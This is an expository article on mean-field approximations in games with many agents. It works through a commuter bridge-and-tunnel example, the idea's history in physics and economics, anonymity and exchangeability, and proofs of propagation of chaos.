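# Mean-field approximations for games with very many agents

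## What does a mean-field approximation replace in a game with many agents?

In game theory, a game is any situation in which several decision-makers affect one another's results. A mean-field approximation is a way of analysing a game with a very large number of similar participants. It replaces the other individuals that each participant faces with their distribution, meaning the share of them in each possible situation.

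For a driver crossing a bridge on the way to work, it matters a great deal how full the bridge is, but not which particular cars are on it. No single car changes the traffic by much. Besides traffic, *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Carmona and Laurière, 2026) lists robot swarms, power grids, epidemics and financial markets as areas where researchers have used models of this kind.

### The parts of the game

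An agent is one decision-maker, here a driver. Its state is its current situation, such as which of five roads the car is on. Its action is what it does next, such as staying on the road or turning off. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action based on its state. The rule may involve chance, as in "on the bridge, leave at the next exit with probability 0.3". Its reward is a number it receives at each moment, which for a driver could be minus the minutes lost.

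An agent wants a policy that earns a large total reward over time. Carmona and Laurière write the total for agent $i$, when the agents use the policies $\pi$, as

$$J^i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_n \gamma^n \, r^i(X_n, a_n^1, \dots, a_n^N)\Big].$$

Here $n$ counts time steps, $X_n$ is the state of the whole system, $a_n^1$ to $a_n^N$ are the actions of all $N$ agents, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random outcomes. The difficulty is that agent $i$'s reward, $r^i$, depends on what every agent does.

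So an agent's best policy is defined only relative to the other agents' policies. Game theory usually handles this with the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one for each agent, from which no agent gains by deviating alone. The exploitability of a set of policies is the most that one agent could gain by deviating alone. It is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive otherwise. If it is at most some small number epsilon, the policies form an epsilon-Nash equilibrium.

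In a toy version of the commute, 100 drivers each choose once between a tunnel, which always takes 20 minutes, and a bridge, which takes 10 minutes plus 20 minutes times the share of drivers who use it. If 40 drivers take the bridge, it takes 18 minutes. A tunnel driver who switched would be the 41st on the bridge and need 18.2 minutes, saving 1.8, so the exploitability is 1.8 minutes. If 50 drivers take the bridge, both routes take 20 minutes. A driver who switched to the bridge would need 20.2 minutes, and one who switched to the tunnel would still need 20, so no driver can save time by switching and this is a Nash equilibrium.

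The bridge time in this game depends on the empirical distribution, the fraction of the $N$ agents in each state at a given moment (half on the bridge, half in the tunnel). The agents are also weakly coupled, meaning that each affects any other only through the empirical distribution, with an influence of order $1/N$. One more car on the bridge adds 12 seconds to every other car's crossing there when there are 100 drivers, and about a tenth of a second when there are 10,000. The drivers' combined choices still determine whether the crossing takes 10 minutes or 30. Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006), in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, identify this combination of negligible individual influence and significant population influence as the common feature of the systems they study.

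### Why the exact game is out of reach

In the five-road example with 100 drivers, each driver is on one of five roads, so there are $5^{100}$ joint states. That is about $8 \times 10^{69}$, far more than the roughly $10^{50}$ atoms in the Earth. A policy that takes full account of the other drivers has to prescribe an action in each joint state.

The number of joint actions grows in the same way. If each agent has $k$ actions, $N$ agents have $k^N$ joint actions, so 100 drivers with two options each have about $10^{30}$. A table that records how good each joint action is in each joint state becomes ten times larger with each additional driver.

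Apart from its size, the game is hard to solve because each agent's best policy depends on the policies of all the others. A solution for one driver holds only until the other 99 solve their own problems. Drivers who learn by trial and error face a similar difficulty, because the traffic each one is learning about changes as the others learn.

The standard solution concept for such games in economics is the Markov perfect equilibrium, in which a player's policy may depend on the current state of every player. *Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players* (Adlakha, Johari and Weintraub, 2011) argues that when there are many players, this equilibrium cannot be computed and is implausible because it assumes players track exactly what everyone else is doing. A faster computer would solve only the first problem. Real commuters do not track 99 other cars, so a model in which they do would describe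 them poorly even if someone solved it.

### The approximation in three steps

The first step replaces the other agents with their empirical distribution. The driver tracks the fraction of cars on each road instead of the location of each car, which cuts the $8 \times 10^{69}$ joint states to a few million possible lists of counts. This also makes simulation faster. Computing the effect of every agent on every other takes on the order of $N^2$ operations per time step, but Carmona and Laurière put the number at order $N$ if the agents interact only through a fixed number of averages. For 10,000 drivers, that reduces roughly a hundred million operations to ten thousand.

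This replacement is exact only if payoffs don't depend on which agent does what. It also excludes every policy that singles out a particular agent, such as punishing a driver who cut in yesterday. It seems doubtful, too, when agents differ greatly, when each interacts with only a few neighbours, or when one agent is very large, such as a bus company with half the vehicles.

Step two replaces the random empirical distribution with a deterministic one. If each driver in the bridge-and-tunnel game chooses a route by tossing a fair coin, the share on the bridge is random. With 100 drivers, it typically differs from one half by about 5 percentage points, which changes the crossing time by a minute. With 10,000 drivers, it typically differs by half a percentage point, which changes the crossing time by 6 seconds. The approximation sets the share to exactly one half. This deterministic distribution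 is called the population distribution, or the mean field.

The law of large numbers justifies replacing the average of many independent coin flips with its expected value. Drivers on a real network are not independent because they slow one another down. Making the same replacement for them requires an argument that weak coupling leaves them nearly independent. Randomness that affects all the drivers at once, such as a snowstorm, does not average out, however many drivers there are.

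Step three solves one agent's problem against the mean field. Once the share on the bridge is known, the crowd can be treated as fixed, like the length of the road, and a single decision-maker, the representative agent, faces an ordinary optimisation problem. On the five-road network, this agent has five states to consider at each moment.

The distribution that the representative agent responds to must be the one that arises when everyone adopts that agent's policy. In the toy game, tossing a fair coin meets this condition. If half the drivers are on the bridge, both routes take 20 minutes, so the coin is as good a policy as any. If everyone tosses it, about half the drivers end up on the bridge, and exactly half do in the limit. A policy that is optimal against the distribution it produces is called a mean-field equilibrium. It is harder to determine whether one exists in general, whether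 it is unique, and how agents could find or learn it. The case in which the agents share one goal instead of competing is also harder.

The mean-field solution is slightly wrong when applied to the finite game. If 100 drivers all choose by coin toss, one who simply takes the tunnel saves 3 seconds on average, because the limiting calculation left out the delay that her own car adds to the bridge. Among 10,000 drivers she saves 0.03 seconds. A driver with a live traffic feed who saw everybody else's choice before making her own would gain about 24 seconds in the small population and 2.4 in the large one. Most of the error in her case comes from treating the random share of drivers on each route as constant, and that part shrinks more slowly as the population grows.

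### Where the idea came from

The term comes from physics. According to *Phase Transition in Conditional Curie-Weiss Model* (2016), Johannes Diderik van der Waals derived the first mean-field theory in the 1870s to explain experimental data from 1869, and Pierre Weiss derived one for magnets in 1907. In the simplest model of a magnet, each atom carries a spin that points up ($+1$) or down ($-1$). An outside field $h$ acts on each spin, and each neighbouring spin pulls on it with strength $K$. Those neighbours are in turn pulled by their own neighbours, so an exact calculation has to handle all the spins together.

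The mean-field calculation, which *Theories of Matter* (2010) sets out, keeps one spin and replaces the actual values of all the others by their averages. If every spin has the same average $m$ and the same number $z$ of neighbours, the result reduces to

$$m = \tanh(h + K z m).$$

The unknown $m$ appears on both sides of the equation because the average that the one spin responds to must equal the average that it produces. The fair coin had to meet the same kind of condition. This self-consistency carried over to games more directly than any other part of the physics.

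Spins do not make choices, and the part of the theory that deals with choice came from economics, where theorists had long assumed markets so large that no single trader affects the price. Aumann (1964), in *Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, pointed out that their mathematics contradicted this assumption, because with finitely many traders each one's influence may be small but is never zero. He instead modeled the traders as a continuum, like the points on a line. Totals then become integrals, and changing an integrand at a single point does not change the integral, so one trader's actions have exactly no effect on the totals.

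Aumann compared this with fluid mechanics, which treats water as continuous because following its molecules one by one would be hopeless. He used the model to prove that the market outcomes that prices can support are the same as those that no group of traders could improve on by trading among themselves. The result is false for any finite number of traders. He also noted that some participants, such as General Motors, are not anonymous, and that a market containing one needs a mixed model in which a few traders count individually.

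*Equilibrium points of nonatomic games* (Schmeidler, 1973) extended the use of a continuum of players from markets to games in general. It generalised Nash's theorem by proving that an equilibrium exists in these games, and showed that, under a restriction on the payoffs, there is an equilibrium in which no player needs to randomise. Drivers choosing among several roads are a standard example. Each player chooses only once, so the model doesn't describe how the crowd changes over time.

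*Anonymous Sequential Games* (Jovanovic and Rosenthal, 1986 working paper, published in a journal in 1988) added time. Each agent has a state that changes from period to period, and the distribution of states changes with it. The paper assumed step two, that this distribution evolves without randomness, and proved that an equilibrium exists. Bergin and Bernhardt (1989) extended the existence theorem to games with aggregate uncertainty, the economists' term for shocks like the snowstorm.

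The modern theory dates from the mid-2000s, when two groups developed it independently. Huang and colleagues, who were control engineers, wanted to reduce the information each agent needs. A standard Nash analysis requires every agent to know the states of all the others, while theirs requires each agent to know only its own state and some statistics about the population. They noted that most earlier work on large games was static, and they acknowledged taking their method from the physics of interacting particles. The mathematicians Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions gave the theory its name. *Mean field games* (Lasry and Lions, 2007) surveys their own models of economics and finance, in which very many rational players with limited information base their choices on aggregates that those choices produce.

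At about the same time, *Oblivious Equilibrium* (Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy, 2005) reached a similar construction from industrial economics. Its agents are firms that invest to improve their products. The usual algorithms needed time and memory in proportion to the number of relevant system states, even when a state recorded only how many firms were at each quality level. The paper therefore lets each firm decide from its own quality and the long-run average state of the industry, ignoring what its rivals are currently doing. This is simpler than the mean-field games of the other two groups, in which the distribution may change over time.

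Weintraub and colleagues then computed an upper bound on how much a firm could gain, as a percentage of its value, by dropping the oblivious policy and tracking the industry in full. This gain is the exploitability measured against the best-informed deviator. Where consumers care little about quality, the bound was under 0.5% with only five firms. Where they care a lot, it was 5% with five firms, under 3% with 40 and under 1% with 400. The approximation can still fail in a large industry if one firm with extremely high quality dominates the market, since its rivals cannot safely ignore what it does.

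## Why can a large game be described without saying which agent is which?

The first step of the approximation drops the agents' names and keeps only the number of agents in each state. Unlike the later steps, it introduces no error, even with three agents, if three assumptions hold. First, all agents have the same states, actions, reward function and transition probabilities (the chances of moving from one state to another). Second, the game is anonymous, meaning that an agent's rewards and transitions depend on how many others are in each state, not on who they are. Third, all agents share one policy, which may depend on an agent's own state and on the number of agents in each state, but not on names or past events.

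People often use the word "symmetry" for all of these assumptions without distinguishing them. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024) distinguish them in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* They require their $N$-player game to be anonymous and to have the same rules for every player, but let each player have its own policy.

### What each assumption does

A game can have the same rules for everyone without being anonymous. Suppose four drivers are listed in a ring, and each earns 1 if the next driver in the ring is on the same road. Two are on the bridge and two are in the tunnel. If the bridge drivers are next to each other in the ring, the group earns 2 in total. If they are opposite each other, it earns 0. Each road has two drivers in both cases, so no formula based only on the number of drivers on each road can give the right payoffs.

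Agents may need different policies even when none of them cares which of the others chose what. *Symmetries and the Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibrium* (Brandt, Fischer and Holzer, 2008) gives an example with three players, Ann, Bob and Cat, who each choose action A or B. The game is anonymous, meaning that each player's payoff depends on their own action and on how many others choose each action, but not on which others do. The players have different payoff functions. Ann earns 1 for A whatever the others do. Bob earns 1 for A unless both others choose B, in which case he earns 1 for B. Cat earns 1 for B if the other two match, and otherwise nothing. Ann will choose A, so Bob will too, and then Cat will choose B. This is the only Nash equilibrium, and no shared policy can produce it.

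This problem disappears when everyone has the same rules. In *Notes on Equilibria in Symmetric Games*, Cheng, Reeves and colleagues (2004) derive from Nash's theorem that every finite game with the same rules for everyone has an equilibrium in which all players use the same policy. In the bridge-and-tunnel game with 100 drivers, that policy is to take the bridge with probability 49/99. On average, 49 of a driver's 99 rivals then take the bridge, so her own car would be the 50th, and either route would take her 20 minutes on average.

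Requiring a shared policy still rules out some equilibria of the same game, such as those in which 50 particular drivers always take the bridge and the other 50 never do. When agents have a common goal, this restriction can lower the best payoff they can achieve. In an example from *For Learning in Symmetric Teams* (2022), two identical taxis each choose between two options, and the team earns 2 if they choose differently and 1 if they choose the same. With fixed roles, the team earns 2. Under the best shared policy, each taxi flips a fair coin, and the team earns 1.5 on average. Arabneydi and Aghdam (2019), in *Deep Teams*, accept such losses for fairness, arguing that an allocation of electricity that discriminates against some users may lead to protest even if its total cost is the lowest possible.

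### Why the counts are enough

Let $f$ be a function of the other agents' states whose value does not change when two agents swap states. Sorting the list of states, with everyone in state 1 first, then everyone in state 2, and so on, only changes the order, so $f$ has the same value on the sorted list as on the original. The number of agents in each state determines the sorted list. For example, three agents in state 1 and two in state 2 give 1, 1, 1, 2, 2. So $f$ depends only on these counts.

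In an anonymous game, an agent's reward and transition probabilities depend only on its own state, its action and the number of agents in each state. The agent can therefore predict them without knowing which of the other agents are in which states.

It remains to show that the counts can be followed over time without the names. Under fixed policies that use only the current joint state, the joint states form a Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends only on where it is now. Grouping the states of a Markov chain usually destroys this property, because the past may hold clues about which member of the group the process is in. Under the three assumptions it survives. Write $m$ for the counts, with $m_x$ agents in state $x$. Under the shared policy $\pi$, an agent in state $x$ moves to state $y$ with probability

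$$q_m(x,y) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid x, m)\, p(y \mid x, a, m),$$

where $p$ is the transition probability. Every agent in state $x$ has the same chances, so the $m_x$ agents there act like $m_x$ separate throws of one loaded die. Adding up the arrivals from all the states gives the next counts. The calculation uses $m$ and nothing else about the joint state, so the counts are a Markov chain themselves.

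If three drivers each take the bridge or the tunnel every day, there are $2^3 = 8$ joint states but only four possible counts of drivers on the bridge. Suppose a driver who took the bridge today switches tomorrow with probability 1/2, and a driver who took the tunnel switches with probability 1/4. The chances for tomorrow are then as follows.

| On the bridge today | Joint states with this count | 0 tomorrow | 1 tomorrow | 2 tomorrow | 3 tomorrow |
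|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 27/64 | 27/64 | 9/64 | 1/64 |
| 1 | 3 | 9/32 | 15/32 | 7/32 | 1/32 |
| 2 | 3 | 3/16 | 7/16 | 5/16 | 1/16 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 |

For example, suppose one of the three drivers is on the bridge today and the other two are in the tunnel. The bridge is empty tomorrow if she leaves it (probability 1/2) and both others stay in the tunnel (probability 3/4 each). The probability of this is 1/2 × 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/32, whichever driver she is. If the switching probabilities depended on how full the bridge was, each row would use its own pair, but the argument would be the same.

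Now suppose one driver, Dana, has a different policy and never switches. If only one driver is on the bridge today, the chance that the bridge is empty tomorrow is 0 if that driver is Dana and 3/8 if it is anyone else. Today's count alone no longer determines the odds for tomorrow, and past counts add information. For example, if the bridge has not been empty for 50 days, Dana is almost certainly on it. *Markov Chain Aggregation for Simple Agent-Based Models on Symmetric Networks* (2012) describes the same problem in models of how opinions spread, where adding up agents who differ from one another generally gives a process that is not a Markov chain.

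A central planner doesn't need all the agents to follow the same policy. *Mean Field Markov Decision Processes* (Bäuerle, 2021) studies a planner who controls all the agents and may send two agents in the same state to different places. Bäuerle proves that the planner only has to decide how many agents in each state take each action. In her example, five agents stand on the corners of a triangle, two of them on corner 1. The planner may send one of those two to corner 2 and the other to corner 3, and the total reward is the same whichever one goes to corner 2.

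### How much smaller the game becomes

To count the possible counts for 100 drivers on five roads, draw 100 stars in a row and separate them into five groups with four bars. Each way of choosing 4 of the 104 positions for the bars gives a different set of counts, so there are

$$\binom{104}{4} = 4{,}598{,}126$$

of them, in place of $5^{100}$ joint states. The grouping is very uneven. The counts with all 100 drivers on the first road stand for a single joint state, while those with 20 drivers on each road stand for about $10^{66}$.

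With five states, the number of possible counts grows roughly as the fourth power of the population, so there are about 70 million for 200 drivers. The saving depends heavily on the number of states. If each of the 100 drivers could be on any of 50 roads, there would be more than $10^{39}$ possible counts, and computing an exact solution would again be infeasible.

When describing the population around an agent, modelers can include that agent or leave it out. Either way, the information is the same, because an agent that knows its own state can add or subtract itself. The fraction of agents in any state differs by at most $1/N$ between the two conventions. A driver on a bridge with 49 of the other 99 drivers shares it with about 49.5% of the others, and 50% of all drivers are there if she counts herself. The same gap separates the 49/99 in the exact equilibrium from the 1/2 in the limit.

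For computation, Wiedenbeck and Brinkman (2023), in *Data Structures for Deviation Payoffs*, recommend that a payoff table count only how many opponents choose each action, leaving out the agent itself. With 100 players and five actions, this reduces the entries for each action from 4,598,126 to 4,421,275. A compact table does not by itself make an equilibrium easy to find, but this change and several others made their search for equilibria about ten thousand times faster. Games with dozens to hundreds of players then became practical to solve without an approximation.

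An agent that departs from the shared policy gains nothing from knowing names either, as long as the others ignore them. Its own state and the number of other agents in each state determine its rewards and the odds of what happens next, so some best reply uses only this information. For a driver on the five-road network, such a reply covers $5 \times 4{,}421{,}275$, or about 22 million, situations. An equilibrium in a shared policy that ignores names is therefore also an equilibrium of the full game, in which agents are free to track one another. The full game may also have other equilibria, such as ones in which agents punish particular opponents.

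These counts are counts of states. Many learning methods instead summarise the other agents by their average action, which is undefined when some agents are not acting, as Yang (2026) points out in *Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony*. For example, a driver halfway across a bridge has a state but no choice to make. Under a shared policy, the state counts also give the expected number of agents taking each action, so leaving the actions out loses little information.

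### Exchangeable agents need not be independent

Anonymity is a property of the game's rules, and the corresponding property of the agents' random states is exchangeability. The states are exchangeable if relabelling the agents leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. If the drivers choose their first routes independently and with the same probabilities, their routes are exchangeable on the first day. Under the three assumptions, the routes remain exchangeable on every later day.

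Given how many exchangeable agents are in each state, all arrangements with those counts are equally likely. *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis, 2024) calls this the key observation behind the finite theorems below. If exactly one of three exchangeable drivers is on the bridge, each driver has probability 1/3 of being the one there. The probabilities of having zero, one, two or three drivers on the bridge therefore determine the probabilities of all eight joint states.

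Exchangeable agents need not be independent, and the share on the bridge need not settle down to its average as $N$ grows. Suppose all the drivers use a navigation app that lists either the bridge or the tunnel first, depending on one coin toss each morning. Given that order, each driver independently takes the first route with probability 0.8. The drivers are exchangeable, and each one is on the bridge half the time. But two given drivers are both on the bridge with probability $\tfrac12(0.8^2) + \tfrac12(0.2^2) = 0.34$, compared with 0.25 if they were independent.

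With 10,000 drivers, the share on the bridge is close to 80% on some mornings and close to 20% on the others. It is never near the average of 50%, and adding drivers does not bring it closer. The bridge takes 26 minutes on crowded mornings and 14 on quiet ones. Four out of five of a driver's bridge crossings fall on crowded mornings, so her average crossing takes 23.6 minutes. An analyst who used the 50% average would calculate 20 minutes for both routes and wrongly conclude that no driver has a reason to change. A driver who always takes the tunnel saves about 1.8 minutes a day compared with one who follows the crowd, whether there are a thousand drivers or a million.

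The counts are still a valid description here. Bäuerle's model includes shocks that hit all agents alike, and if the app tosses a new coin every morning, the odds for tomorrow's counts depend only on today's counts. If it tossed once and kept the result for months, past counts would help to guess the result, and an exact description would have to include that result too.

In the 1930s Bruno de Finetti proved that, in an infinite population with two states, hidden lotteries of this kind are the only source of dependence that exchangeability allows. Any infinite exchangeable population behaves as if someone first drew a probability $p$ at random and each agent then independently entered the first state with probability $p$. Hewitt and Savage (1955), in *Symmetric measures on Cartesian products*, extended the theorem to much more general sets of states, with a randomly drawn distribution $Q$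 in place of $p$. In symbols, the probability that the first $k$ agents are in states $x_1, \dots, x_k$ is

$$\int Q(x_1)\,Q(x_2)\cdots Q(x_k)\; d\mu(Q),$$

where $\mu$ is the law of the lottery. Probabilists call this a mixture of independent populations. In the app example, $\mu$ puts half its weight on $p = 0.8$ and half on $p = 0.2$. If $\mu$ puts all its weight on one distribution, the agents are independent.

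The theorem is false for finite populations. Gavalakis and colleagues repeat a counterexample by Persi Diaconis, which in this setting is a pair of drivers who always take different routes, with a fair coin deciding who takes the bridge. The drivers are exchangeable, but their choices are not a mixture in which each driver independently takes the bridge with the same random probability $p$. In such a mixture, the probability that both take the bridge is the average of $p^2$, which is zero only if $p$ is always 0. The probability that both take the tunnel is the average of $(1-p)^2$, which is zero only if $p$ is always 1. These drivers never take the same route, so both probabilities would have to be zero, which is impossible. In general, a random $p$ can make agents' choices positively correlated but not negatively correlated.

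Diaconis and Freedman (1980), in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, showed that such avoidance is weak in any small group taken from a large population. Take $k$ agents from an exchangeable population of $N$, each in one of $c$ states. The variation distance between the joint law of the $k$ agents and the nearest mixture is at most

$$\frac{2ck}{N},$$

and if there are infinitely many states, the bound is $k(k-1)/N$. Variation distance here means twice the largest difference between the probabilities that two laws give to the same event. For ten drivers out of 10,000 on five roads, the bound is 0.01, so no event involving those ten has a probability more than half a percentage point away from its value under the mixture. Diaconis and Freedman also gave examples showing that neither rate can be improved.

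Their proof compares two ways of drawing balls from an urn. Once the counts are known, picking $k$ agents is like drawing $k$ balls without putting any back, while independent agents correspond to putting each ball back before the next draw. The two procedures differ only if some ball comes up twice. With replacement, each pair of draws picks the same ball with probability $1/N$, and there are $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, so the chance of a repeat is at most $k(k-1)/(2N)$. The definition of variation distance doubles this, which gives the bound for infinitely many states. The same bound holds for finitely many states, and for small groups it is often tighter than the finite-state bound. If exactly 50 of 100 drivers, chosen at random, are on the bridge, the bound for a pair of drivers is 0.02, while the pair's actual distance from two independent fair coins is about 0.01.

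The bound compares the group with a mixture, and the app's coin produces a mixture, so exchangeability alone cannot rule out such a coin. Ruling it out requires an argument about how strongly the agents influence one another.

### What the counts leave out

Counts don't show which agent is in which state, so they can't be used to track one agent through time. In the three-driver example, the number on the bridge is often 1 on two days in a row, but in two out of five of those cases a different driver is on it the second day. To find out how long a typical driver keeps using the bridge, a modeler has to track one driver alongside the counts.

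The counts also leave out who did what earlier. This doesn't affect the game under the three assumptions, because no agent acts on the past, but a driver who wants to retaliate against someone who cut in yesterday needs that history.

You also can't tell from the counts which agents are correlated with each other. Suppose the 100 drivers are 50 couples, and each couple tosses one fair coin and drives in convoy. The share on the bridge then typically differs from one half by about 7 percentage points instead of 5. An observer with many days of counts could therefore tell that the drivers are not independent, but not who is married to whom. If the couples also switch routes together, the pairing affects the dynamics, because two drivers on the bridge leave together if they are a couple and separately if they are not. The proof that the counts form a Markov chain doesn't apply here, because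 it assumed a separate throw of the die for each agent and each couple shares one. A modeler could restore the reduction by treating each couple as a single agent.

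## Why do weakly coupled agents behave almost independently?

If drivers start from independent random states, have their own sources of randomness, and are only weakly coupled, two of them can become correlated only because each slightly changes the traffic that the other meets. This effect shrinks as the population grows, so over a fixed period, any fixed group of drivers becomes independent in the limit of infinitely many drivers. Drivers who share a navigation app, however, stay correlated however many of them there are, because the same random signal reaches them all.

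Weakly coupled agents who are nearly independent at the start are still nearly independent later, a result probabilists call propagation of chaos. "Chaos" was the mathematician Mark Kac's term for near-independence among the molecules of a gas. The theorem takes the agents' policies as given, so it doesn't show how much a selfish agent could gain by changing hers.

### The finite system and its limit

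Let $X^i_t$ be the state of agent $i$ at time $t$, for example the time at which a commuter leaves home, which she adjusts from day to day. In the standard continuous model, the state changes over a short time $dt$ by

$$dX^i_t = b(X^i_t, \mu^N_t)\,dt + \sigma\, dB^i_t .$$

Here $\mu^N_t$ is the empirical distribution. The drift $b$ is the average speed at which the state moves, and it depends on the agent's policy and the rules of the game. Each agent has its own independent Brownian motion $B^i$, a continuous random walk whose displacement after time $t$ has variance $t$, and $\sigma$ is the strength of this noise.

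The limit has the same form, with the population distribution $\mu_t$ in place of the empirical one:

$$dX_t = b(X_t, \mu_t)\,dt + \sigma\, dB_t, \qquad \mu_t = \text{the law of } X_t .$$

The McKean-Vlasov equation describes one agent whose motion depends on the probability distribution of its own state.

With finitely many states, the same idea can be worked out with arithmetic alone. Suppose a driver who took the bridge today switches to the tunnel tomorrow with probability equal to today's share of drivers on the bridge, and a tunnel driver switches with probability 1/4. If the bridge share is $s$ today, then in the limit it is $s(1-s) + (1-s)/4$ tomorrow. Starting from 50%, the population flow is 50%, 37.5%, 39.1%, and then stays at about 39%. The share follows a slightly different random path in each run of the finite game.

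### Independent agents and a steady crowd

For exchangeable agents, independence within small groups and convergence of the empirical distribution to a fixed one are the same property. Let $s_i$ be 1 if driver $i$ is on the bridge and 0 otherwise. The variance of the share on the bridge is

$$\frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{Var}(s_1) + \Big(1 - \frac1N\Big)\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_1, s_2).$$

The first term vanishes as $N$ grows, so the variance of the share goes to zero exactly when the covariance between two drivers does. In the app example, the covariance is $0.34 - 0.25 = 0.09$ for any $N$. The standard deviation of the share therefore never falls below 0.3, which is the distance from 50% to either 80% or 20%.

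The lecture notes *Kac's propagation of chaos* (2026) prove the general statement. The argument for the other direction again compares drawing $k$ agents with and without replacement, which differ by order $k^2/N$. Checking pairs of agents is enough. The review *Propagation of chaos* (Chaintron and Diez, 2021) lists independence of any two agents in the limit as equivalent to independence of any $k$.

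### The proof by twins

The best-known proof comes from lectures by the probabilist Alain-Sol Sznitman. In it, each real agent has an imaginary twin that starts in the same state and receives the same random kicks but responds to $\mu_t$ instead of the empirical distribution. Since $\mu_t$ is deterministic, a twin's path depends only on its own start and kicks, so the twins are exactly independent and each has the law $\mu_t$. The remaining step is to show that the real agents stay close to their twins.

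An agent and its twin receive the same kicks, which cancel in the difference between them, so only the drifts can separate the two. Suppose the drift is an average of pairwise influences, $b(x,\mu) = \int K(x,y)\,\mu(dy)$, where $K$ is at most $C$ in size and has Lipschitz constant $L$ in each argument, so moving either agent changes $K$ by at most $L$ times the distance moved. The two drifts differ for two reasons.

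- The $N$ twins are only a sample from $\mu_t$, so their average influence is not exactly the influence of $\mu_t$. Because the twins are independent, their errors partly cancel, and the typical error is at most $2C/\sqrt N$.
- The real agents have already moved away from their twins. If the average gap is $g(t)$, the agent's own displacement adds at most $L g(t)$ to the difference, and the displacement of the others adds at most $L g(t)$ again.

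Together these give

$$g'(t) \le 2L\,g(t) + \frac{2C}{\sqrt N}, \qquad g(0) = 0,$$

and solving for $g$ yields

$$g(t) \le \frac{C}{L\sqrt N}\,\big(e^{2Lt} - 1\big).$$

At any fixed time, the gap $g(t)$ goes to zero like $1/\sqrt N$. A group of $k$ agents is then within $k\,g(t)$ of $k$ independent twins, which proves propagation of chaos. *Entropy on the path space and application to singular diffusions* (Cattiaux, 2024) states a stronger form, in which the $1/\sqrt N$ bound covers the largest gap up to a time $T$. Chaintron and Diez also allow the noise to depend on the distribution. The random kicks to an agent and its twin then no longer cancel exactly, but their difference is small for the same reasons.

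The constant can grow very quickly with time. With $C = L = 1$ and 10,000 agents, the bound is 0.064 at time 1 and 220 at time 5. The second value is useless because two paths whose drifts are at most 1 in size cannot be more than 10 apart after 5 units of time. The bound is informative until about time $(\log N)/(4L)$, which is 2.3 for 10,000 agents and 3.5 for a million.

Henry McKean's original proof, which Chaintron and Diez present alongside Sznitman's, does not assume that the limit exists. It compares a system of $N$ agents with a larger one in which the first $N$ agents have the same starting states and noise, and shows that each agent's path converges as the system grows. McKean then has to show that the limiting path does not depend on the other agents' starting states and noise. He uses a theorem of Hewitt and Savage, by which an event that depends on infinitely many independent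 draws from the same distribution, but not on their order, has probability 0 or 1. The influence of an infinite crowd of independent agents therefore cannot be random, so it cannot act as a hidden source of randomness like the app's coin.

The argument depends on the Lipschitz constant $L$. Suppose each of 10,000 drivers tosses a fair coin on the first day to decide whether to take a bridge, and on the second day takes it if fewer than half of the drivers did so the day before. The share on the first day is 50%, give or take half a percentage point, and on the second day either everyone or no one takes the bridge. One driver's choice on the first day can change what all the others do on the second, so the drivers are not weakly coupled, even though each responds only to the distribution. A policy that reacts sharply but continuously has a large $L$, which makes the error grow faster.

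Weak coupling can also cover agents that respond only to others nearby, as in a swarm, if the radius of interaction shrinks slowly enough as $N$ grows. Applied directly in two dimensions, the twin argument requires the radius to shrink no faster than $(\log N)^{-1/6}$, so going from a million agents to a trillion can reduce it by at most 11%. This restriction comes from the method. For agents with constant noise, Chaintron and Diez describe a different argument, by Oelschläger, in which the radius shrinks like a power of $N$, though the number of agents within it must still grow without bound.

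### How quickly the error shrinks with the population

The rate depends on what one wants to know about the population. The most demanding task is to approximate the whole empirical distribution. Its distance from $\mu_t$ is often measured by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the agents would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Even for perfectly independent agents, this error shrinks slowly if the state has many dimensions. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, proved that it is at most of order $N^{-1/2}$ in one dimension, $N^{-1/2}\log(1+N)$ in two and $N^{-1/d}$ in $d \ge 3$ dimensions, provided extreme states are rare enough. Going from 10,000 agents to a million therefore reduces this bound by a factor of 10 in one dimension, 4.6 in three and only 1.6 in ten.

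A uniform distribution on a $d$-dimensional cube shows why. If we divide the cube into $N$ small cubes with sides of order $N^{-1/d}$ and place $N$ agents in it at random, about 37% of the small cubes stay empty. To fill them, some agents would have to move a distance of order $N^{-1/d}$.

This slow rate does not affect every game. When agents have finitely many states, like the drivers on five roads, the error is of order $N^{-1/2}$. The average of a fixed bounded quantity, such as the share of agents in some region, also has an error of order $N^{-1/2}$ in any dimension. If agents respond only to averages of this kind, as in the twin proof, the dimension does not slow their convergence to independence. The dimension does matter for a policy that reacts to the fine shape of the distribution.

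The relative entropy $H_k$ is a standard measure of how far $k$ agents are from being independent. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between the group's actual joint probability and its probability under independence, and it is zero only if the agents are independent and have the law $\mu_t$. Earlier proofs bounded the relative entropy of the whole population of $N$ agents by a constant and assigned each group a share in proportion to its size, which gives a bound on $H_k$ of order $k/N$. Lacker's *Hierarchies, entropy, and quantitative propagation of chaos for mean field diffusions* (2021) improved this bound to order $(k/N)^2$.

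His method compares each group with a group that has one more member. It leads to the inequality

$$\frac{dH_k}{dt} \le \frac{k(k-1)^2}{(N-1)^2}\,M + \gamma k\,(H_{k+1} - H_k),$$

where $M$ measures how much pairwise influences vary and $\gamma$ how strongly the drift reacts to a change in the distribution. The first term comes from the influence of the $k$ agents on one another, which makes up only a fraction $(k-1)/(N-1)$ of the influence on each. The second comes from the outsiders. The states of the group contain some information about an outsider's state, and $H_{k+1} - H_k$ measures how much. Lacker starts from a crude bound for all $N$ agents and works down to $k$, which gives $k^3/N^2$. He then uses the near-independence that he has just established to sharpen the first term, and repeating the calculation gives $k^2/N^2$.

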